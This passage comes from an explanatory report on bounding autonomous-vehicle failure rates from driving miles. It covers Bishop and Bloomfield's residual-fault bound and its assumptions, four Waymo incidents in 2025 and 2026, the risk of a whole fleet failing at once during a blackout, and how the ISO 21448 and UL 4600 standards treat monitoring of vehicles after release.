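N is the hardest input to justify. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from the amount of code, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating the number of road conditions that a machine-learning system would mishandle. If N is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the bound rises to 14 failures per million miles. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely rare faults, in which testing and fixing never lower the failure rate.

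### When the bound's assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the mix of driving stays the same, that fixing one fault doesn't affect the others, and that the developer detects and fixes every fault at its first failure. Bishop and Bloomfield work out what happens when each assumption is false.

When the software is used in a new setting, exposure for that setting starts at zero. If a fleet has driven 271.3 million miles on city streets and 5 million on freeways, the bound for faults that appear only on freeways should be based on the 5 million. With 100 such faults, the bound is 7.4 failures per million freeway miles. Using the full mileage would give 0.14, far too low.

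A bad fix can replace one fault with another, and a software update can add faults. A new fault's exposure starts when it enters the software. Once the fleet has driven far beyond that point, the new fault's largest possible contribution to the risk is about the same as an old one's, so an occasional bad fix makes little difference in the long run. Frequent updates are more of a problem, because some of the faults will always be new.

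If engineers need several failures to diagnose each fault, the bound is multiplied by that number. With five failures per fault, it rises from 1.4 to 6.8 per million miles.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked the theory against an experiment with three versions of a program that together contained 31 distinct faults. Most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum the theory predicted. This is encouraging, but the program was much simpler than a driving system and its test inputs came from a stable distribution. They say their assumptions best suit simple, mass-produced software whose faults are easy to diagnose.

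### Failures and deaths

In this calculation a failure is any wrong behaviour, from stopping for no reason to hitting a pedestrian. Estimating deaths from failures again requires the probability of harm. At 1.4 failures per million miles, there would be 0.14 deaths per 100 million miles if 1 in 1,000 failures is fatal, which is far below the human rate, and 1.4 deaths if 1 in 100 is fatal, which is above it.

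One can instead apply the bound only to faults that kill someone every time they appear. At 271.3 million miles, the bound is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles only if the software started with eight or fewer such faults. If it started with 1,000, the fleet would have to drive 34 billion miles to bring the bound below that rate. The bound is therefore most useful for failures that are frequent and mild, and it can't replace the direct bound on the death rate.

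### Four conditions that Waymo's cars handled badly

Official documents describe several conditions that Waymo's fleet was not prepared for, even after driving a very long distance. The mileages in the table are approximate, and the two for 2026 come from Waymo's quarterly totals.

| Condition | Driverless miles by then | What was new | Reported harm | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, September–November 2025 | 100 million | A software release | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update |
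| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Over 120 million | Dark traffic signals across a large area at once | Blocked streets and delayed emergency crews | Blackout alerts and context for the cars |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Over 220 million | Deep water on a 40 mph road | One empty car swept away | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, April–May 2026 | 225 to 250 million | Closed ramps and coned-off lanes | No injuries listed in the recall report | Freeway pause, then a software update |

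Waymo's fleet had encountered school buses before, and its software already had a feature to keep the cars from obstructing them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22. The company began installing a fix on November 5 and recalled 3,067 vehicles. A log that sorted situations only by what was on the road would not have recorded a new condition, because the change was in the software.

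The flood case shows that a car can detect a danger and still drive into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. This happened in San Antonio, which had two flash flood warnings in effect that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The water swept the empty car away, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. San Antonio is not among the five areas in Waymo's published comparison, so that mileage doesn't show how the cars cope with floods there. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May it was still working on a permanent remedy.

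The construction-zone case shows how a first fix can miss part of the problem. After the six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's recall report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo paused freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway service on June 25, but has since suspended it again. The Arizona Daily Star found no crashes in the federal data that involved Waymo cars and freeway construction in Phoenix.

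The April and May events could count as one fault or two, depending on how finely one sorts faults. If they count as one, that fault caused 13 known events before the June update, so the assumption that a fault is fixed after its first failure was wrong by a factor of 13. The school-bus fault also caused at least 13 events, counting the 12 that led to citations and the first, which did not.

None of the three recall reports mentions an injury, but three conditions provide almost no evidence about the probability of harm. The 95% upper bound on the share of such conditions that would injure someone is 63%. The sample is also skewed because companies issue recalls only for conditions that look dangerous.

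### One condition across a whole fleet

The power cut was the most disruptive of the four cases, although no single car did anything very dangerous. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that day.

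In some cases, though, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed normal volume, so answers took longer and some cars sat at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

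SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a hearing in March 2026, describes the harm. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. (The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.)

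A crash rate would not show any of this. A list of condition types might have missed it too, because "dark traffic signal" was already a known type and only the number of cars requesting help at once was new.

Cars in the same city share a power grid, so a blackout can affect many of them at once. Suppose each of 829 cars meets a blackout on one day in 1,000. If the cars met blackouts independently, fewer than one would be affected on an average day, and the chance of 10 or more on the same day would be about 1 in 50 million. A remote team that could help 10 cars at once would then look more than adequate. With a shared grid, the same average per car could come from 999 days without a blackout and one day when a blackout affects all 829 cars.

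Treating the 1,593 stops as independent would also greatly overstate the precision of the data. Under the Poisson model, a count that large estimates the average to within 5%. But all the stops came from a single blackout, and the next large blackout could cause very few stops or several times as many.

Miles are a poor measure of exposure to events like a major blackout. Suppose a company operates in five cities for a year without one. Its five city-years of exposure give a 95% upper bound of 0.6 major blackouts per city per year. Running twice as many cars in the same cities would double both the miles driven and the number of cars that stall in a blackout, but it wouldn't change the bound.

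The probability of harm can also rise with the number of cars affected. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman was concerned about the scale of the disruption and explained that automated cars generally stop when uncertain. Stopping is often sensible for one car, since an ambulance can drive around it, but hundreds of stopped cars could block the streets that emergency crews need. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of this happening in an earthquake, flood or fire, when far more people would need help.

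Waymo says it now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. These measures address blackouts, but a failure of the mobile network or a sudden evacuation could also make many cars ask for help at once. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge it could handle.

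The cars also share their software, so if one mishandles a new condition, the others could too until they all receive a fix.

### What the safety standards ask

ISO 21448 requires the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small" but doesn't set a numerical limit. According to Birkemeyer and colleagues, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. Koopman and Wagner note that the standard's 2019 edition added a section on monitoring vehicles in the field after release.

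UL 4600, an American standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, puts more emphasis on this monitoring. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific claims in the company's safety case. Some indicators count harm, such as crashes, and others track warning signs, such as near misses. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum novelty rate or death rate either, so the company has to choose its own limits and defend them.

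This flexibility is reasonable, since a shuttle on a closed campus and a robotaxi on a freeway need different limits. But it means following either standard doesn't by itself show that the risk from unseen conditions is below any particular level.

A company could set its own usable limit on near misses in new conditions. Suppose it claims in its safety case that no more than 1 in 100 new conditions leads to a near miss. Over 200 new conditions, it should expect no more than two near misses. If the claim were true, there would be only a 1.7% chance of six or more, so the company could commit in advance to restricting the fleet if the count reached six. At 40 new conditions per million miles, the test would take 5 million miles, which Waymo drives in little more than a week. A similar test for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles.

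Koopman and Wagner would make this kind of monitoring central to the decision to release a car. They accept that no company can prove its car safe before release. They ask instead for a reasonable expectation of safety, based on as much testing as is practicable, and a firm commitment to use feedback after release to improve confidence in that expectation. They reject both waiting for several fatal crashes before acting and lowering standards at release because updates can fix problems later.

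Their approach works only if near misses are much more common than serious harm and the company responds to them quickly. The school-bus case met the first condition, since the monitoring found the fault before any collision. But the response was slower, and Waymo's cars kept receiving citations for passing school buses until November 14, more than seven weeks after the first known event.
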